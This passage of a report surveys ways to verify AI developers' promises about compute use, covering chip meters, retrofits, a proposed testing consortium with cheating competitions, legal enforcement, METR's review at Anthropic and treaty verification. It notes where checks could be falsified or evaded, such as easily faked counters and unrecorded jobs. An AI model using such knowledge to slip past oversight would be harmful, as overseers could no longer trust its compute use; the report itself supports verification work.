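The ratings are also partly a matter of judgement. For the September paper, a second person independently re-rated seven of the 20 mechanisms. The two raters agreed on five, and the second was one step more cautious on the other two. Seven mechanisms are too few to establish much about the other 13.

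### Retrofits and new chips

A verifier can fit an existing data centre with power meters, network taps, seals, cameras and computers for re-runs. IFP calls this equipment "off-chip", because chip makers don't have to develop or integrate it. Software and firmware updates can add location checks, attested logging and memory wipes. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company would also have to agree to the changes.

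A tamper-proof count of a chip's work is much harder to add after the chip is made. Ansari compares three ways to build one. Adapting the counters that chips already have would be cheapest, but their counts would be the easiest to falsify. A chip could instead contain thousands of small security circuits, or work alongside a single guarded processor, as in FlexHEG. Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic regulation of cooperative companies and guarded processors for international agreements.

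The extra circuits would take up little space. One design puts 10,000 security blocks on a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use fewer than 400 million transistors, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks the blocks would need more transistors to withstand physical attacks, but even five times as many would be less than 2.5% of the H100's total.

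The main drawback is how long the meter would take to develop and deploy. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop it, and that it would take another 4 years to become widespread. If a company started now, most frontier chips would have the meter sometime between 2032 and 2034. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company aims to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. AI tools might speed up the design work, but owners would still take years to replace their old chips. Any hardware checks on internal use before 2030 will therefore probably rely on retrofits.

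Another reason to start early, according to Ansari, is that governments can require a meter in nearly all advanced chips only while a few companies make those chips. If manufacturing spreads before the meter is ready, developers could buy chips without one.

### A small field

IFP reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a recap of a one-day meeting in May, reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended. The two figures are compatible, since many people who attend a workshop work mostly on something else. In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), an article in TIME, likewise said that a small group of engineers was developing the technology.

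Two of the most advanced projects have moved beyond single chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' method for re-running inference on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site where it has fitted racks of H100 servers with verification equipment. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. That should provide better evidence than the tests described so far, in which the designers mostly invented the attacks.

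Lucid has 15 employees and raised $13 million of private money in November to sell cryptographic proof of where an AI model ran, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026). Some customers may pay for this proof, such as those who must keep their data in Europe. It is less clear who would pay for a device that checks how a developer uses its own chips, and IFP doubts that industry would develop most of these technologies without help.

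IFP therefore proposes a consortium led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. The consortium would set goals and deadlines, award grants, and give researchers access to expensive hardware. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack more than $3 million. IFP thinks an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions. At $3 million a rack, $30 million would buy 10 racks of 72 GPUs each, about 7% of the number of chips that the developer in the example has.

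The consortium would also run two kinds of prize competitions. Small prizes would reward solutions to well-defined problems, such as classifying workloads despite tampering or making cryptographic proofs faster. An earlier industry-funded competition awarded more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography. Average speed-ups ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, and reached 150 times in one category.

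The larger competition would give each team a cluster using less than a megawatt, enough for about 700 H100s, and have the teams make mock agreements with one another. Teams could win money by cheating undetected or by proving that another team had cheated. The agreements IFP suggests range from a ban on training to a rule that reinforcement learning may only aim to improve alignment. IFP warns that the alignment rule may be impossible to verify even in principle. The developer's 20% cap has the same problem.

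Finally, the consortium would build a verifiable data centre to test whether the parts work together on frontier models at an acceptable cost. Intelligence agencies would try to defeat it. IFP acknowledges that US government involvement might make other countries trust the results less, but considers speed more important.

### What the checks might cost

IFP doesn't say what cost would be acceptable. The nearest thing to a target is the proposal that proofs of training should add less than 10% to the cost of a run.

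For inference, the measured overheads are below that level. Confidential computing reduces throughput by up to 3% with tuned software, CORDE's enforced logging added 0.44% to the time an agent needed, and Amodo's tests suggest that a daily memory wipe would take 3% of the chips' time. Together these would use about 6.3% of the developer's compute, equivalent to 630 chips, worth $11 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. This total is rough because the figures come from different machines and nobody has run all three systems together. It also excludes equipment costs, such as about €2.3 million for storing network traffic.

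Training is more expensive to protect, since encryption alone made its steps 11–13% longer on a single server.

Human evaluators would be cheaper. Ten of them working full-time at the developer, at $500,000 each per year, would cost $5 million a year. They could also start much sooner than most of the hardware could be ready.

### Enforcing the promise by law

IFP thinks a government may be able to enforce limits on its own companies today, without new technology, by threatening legal action. A regulator could demand the developer's usage logs and cloud bills, question its staff under oath, protect employees who report violations, and station evaluators in its offices. The US government has used some of these powers before. In January 2024 it collected information from frontier developers under the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct and question industry for national security. It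 later proposed a permanent reporting rule but never finalised it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already covers internal use. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The law protects whistleblowers and penalises false statements about catastrophic risk. It does not require developers to report how they divide their compute or to let an auditor check the figures.

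SB 53's penalties are also small for this purpose, with fines of at most $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, secretly exceeding the cap was worth $50 million to the developer. A single fine would not deter that developer even if detection were certain, so deterrence would have to come from lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation.

The EU AI Act also applies to AI systems used only inside a company, with narrow exceptions, according to a legal analysis that Ansari cites. One exemption covers AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. The developer might claim this exemption for its research agents, but the claim would be weak if customers also used the same model.

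The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply above 10²⁵ training operations, which the developer could reach in five months if it used its whole research allowance for one run. But the threshold does not count inference, so once a model is trained, the developer could run any number of research agents on it without adding to the total. Ansari also notes that it is still unclear how the Act's duties for internal systems would apply to inference in practice.

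The US SAFE AI Act would go much further, but it is only a discussion draft. Transformer reported in December, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

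Evaluators with a legal right to be on site would fill the largest gap in SB 53. Unlike a power meter, they could ask a researcher what an experiment was for, compare the answer with the team's plans, and talk to colleagues who might disagree.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to staff, internal records, training processes and figures on how a company allocates compute. They define four levels of assurance, from audits that rely heavily on what the company says to audits that could rule out serious deception. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level. They recommend the second level for leading developers in the near term and consider the top two infeasible for now.

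They also warn that some audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks. An auditor who confirmed in March that the developer was using 18% of its compute for capabilities research would know little about the share in April. Continuous hardware records would help most with such findings, by showing the auditor when something had changed.

### What METR learned inside Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the best recent test of human evaluators, which took place at Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. The work totalled roughly half a year for one person. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse data.

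METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main estimate was a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up but was very unsure of that figure.

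Access to Anthropic's private risk report allowed METR to correct the public account. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two in its public report, but just under two in the private version, where it also called a higher figure plausible. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. Chip readings would not have exposed any of these problems.

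The public still had to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and that it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers make faster progress. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to state that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

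METR's assessment was also easier than checking the developer's promises would be. METR was estimating the pace of progress, for which a range from 1.5 to 2.8 is useful. A regulator enforcing a 20% cap would need to know whether the true share was 20% or 26%, and that the developer had left no jobs out of its records. Interviews and company data can't reveal missing jobs that the people interviewed don't know about. Evaluators could demand cloud bills, signed records from chips and the power company's readings, and compare these with what the developer told them.

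METR was also there by consent. A developer with something serious to hide can refuse such a visit or limit what the evaluators see. A legal right of access would make refusal harder, but the evaluators would still need a way to find records that nobody had shown them.

### Rivals who won't accept each other's auditors

Domestic law is less useful when the developer's promise depends on a competitor keeping the same promise. Fortune (2026) reports, citing experts, that AI companies want a neutral, government-backed way to check that everyone is slowing down together.

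Two American companies could both accept an auditor appointed by their government. Neither would see the other's secrets, and each would have to trust the auditor's verdict, much as investors trust a financial audit. Hardware would make the auditor's figures harder to falsify, but audits could begin without it.

Rival states have no regulator or court that both trust, and each would suspect the other's inspectors of spying and its auditors of lying. IFP expects that a reliable agreement made today would require large-scale inspections or the shutdown of data centres, and that intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David, in Somerville, 2026) similarly says that a treaty to pause training would, with current tools, probably mean shutting data centres down and checking them with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow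 the data centres to reopen for permitted work.

Hardware-enabled mechanisms add the most to verification between rival states, because the alternatives there are intrusive or expensive. But Ansari finds that the mechanisms most needed for treaties, including on-chip meters and proofs of training, are among the least mature. Amodo expects any agreement to combine technical checks with audits, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

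Some researchers want to begin with inference, which is easier to verify than training. Under an inference-only agreement, monitored chips could run approved models but not train new ones. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, supports work on this approach but warns against devoting most of the field's effort to it. Verifying training as well would let states permit some training within agreed limits.

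The developer could use inference-only checks to prove part of its promise. If the checks covered 8,000 of its 10,000 declared chips, the verifier would know that no more than 20% of the declared chips could be used for training. But agents on the monitored chips could still design experiments and write training code, so somebody would have to read a sample of their requests.
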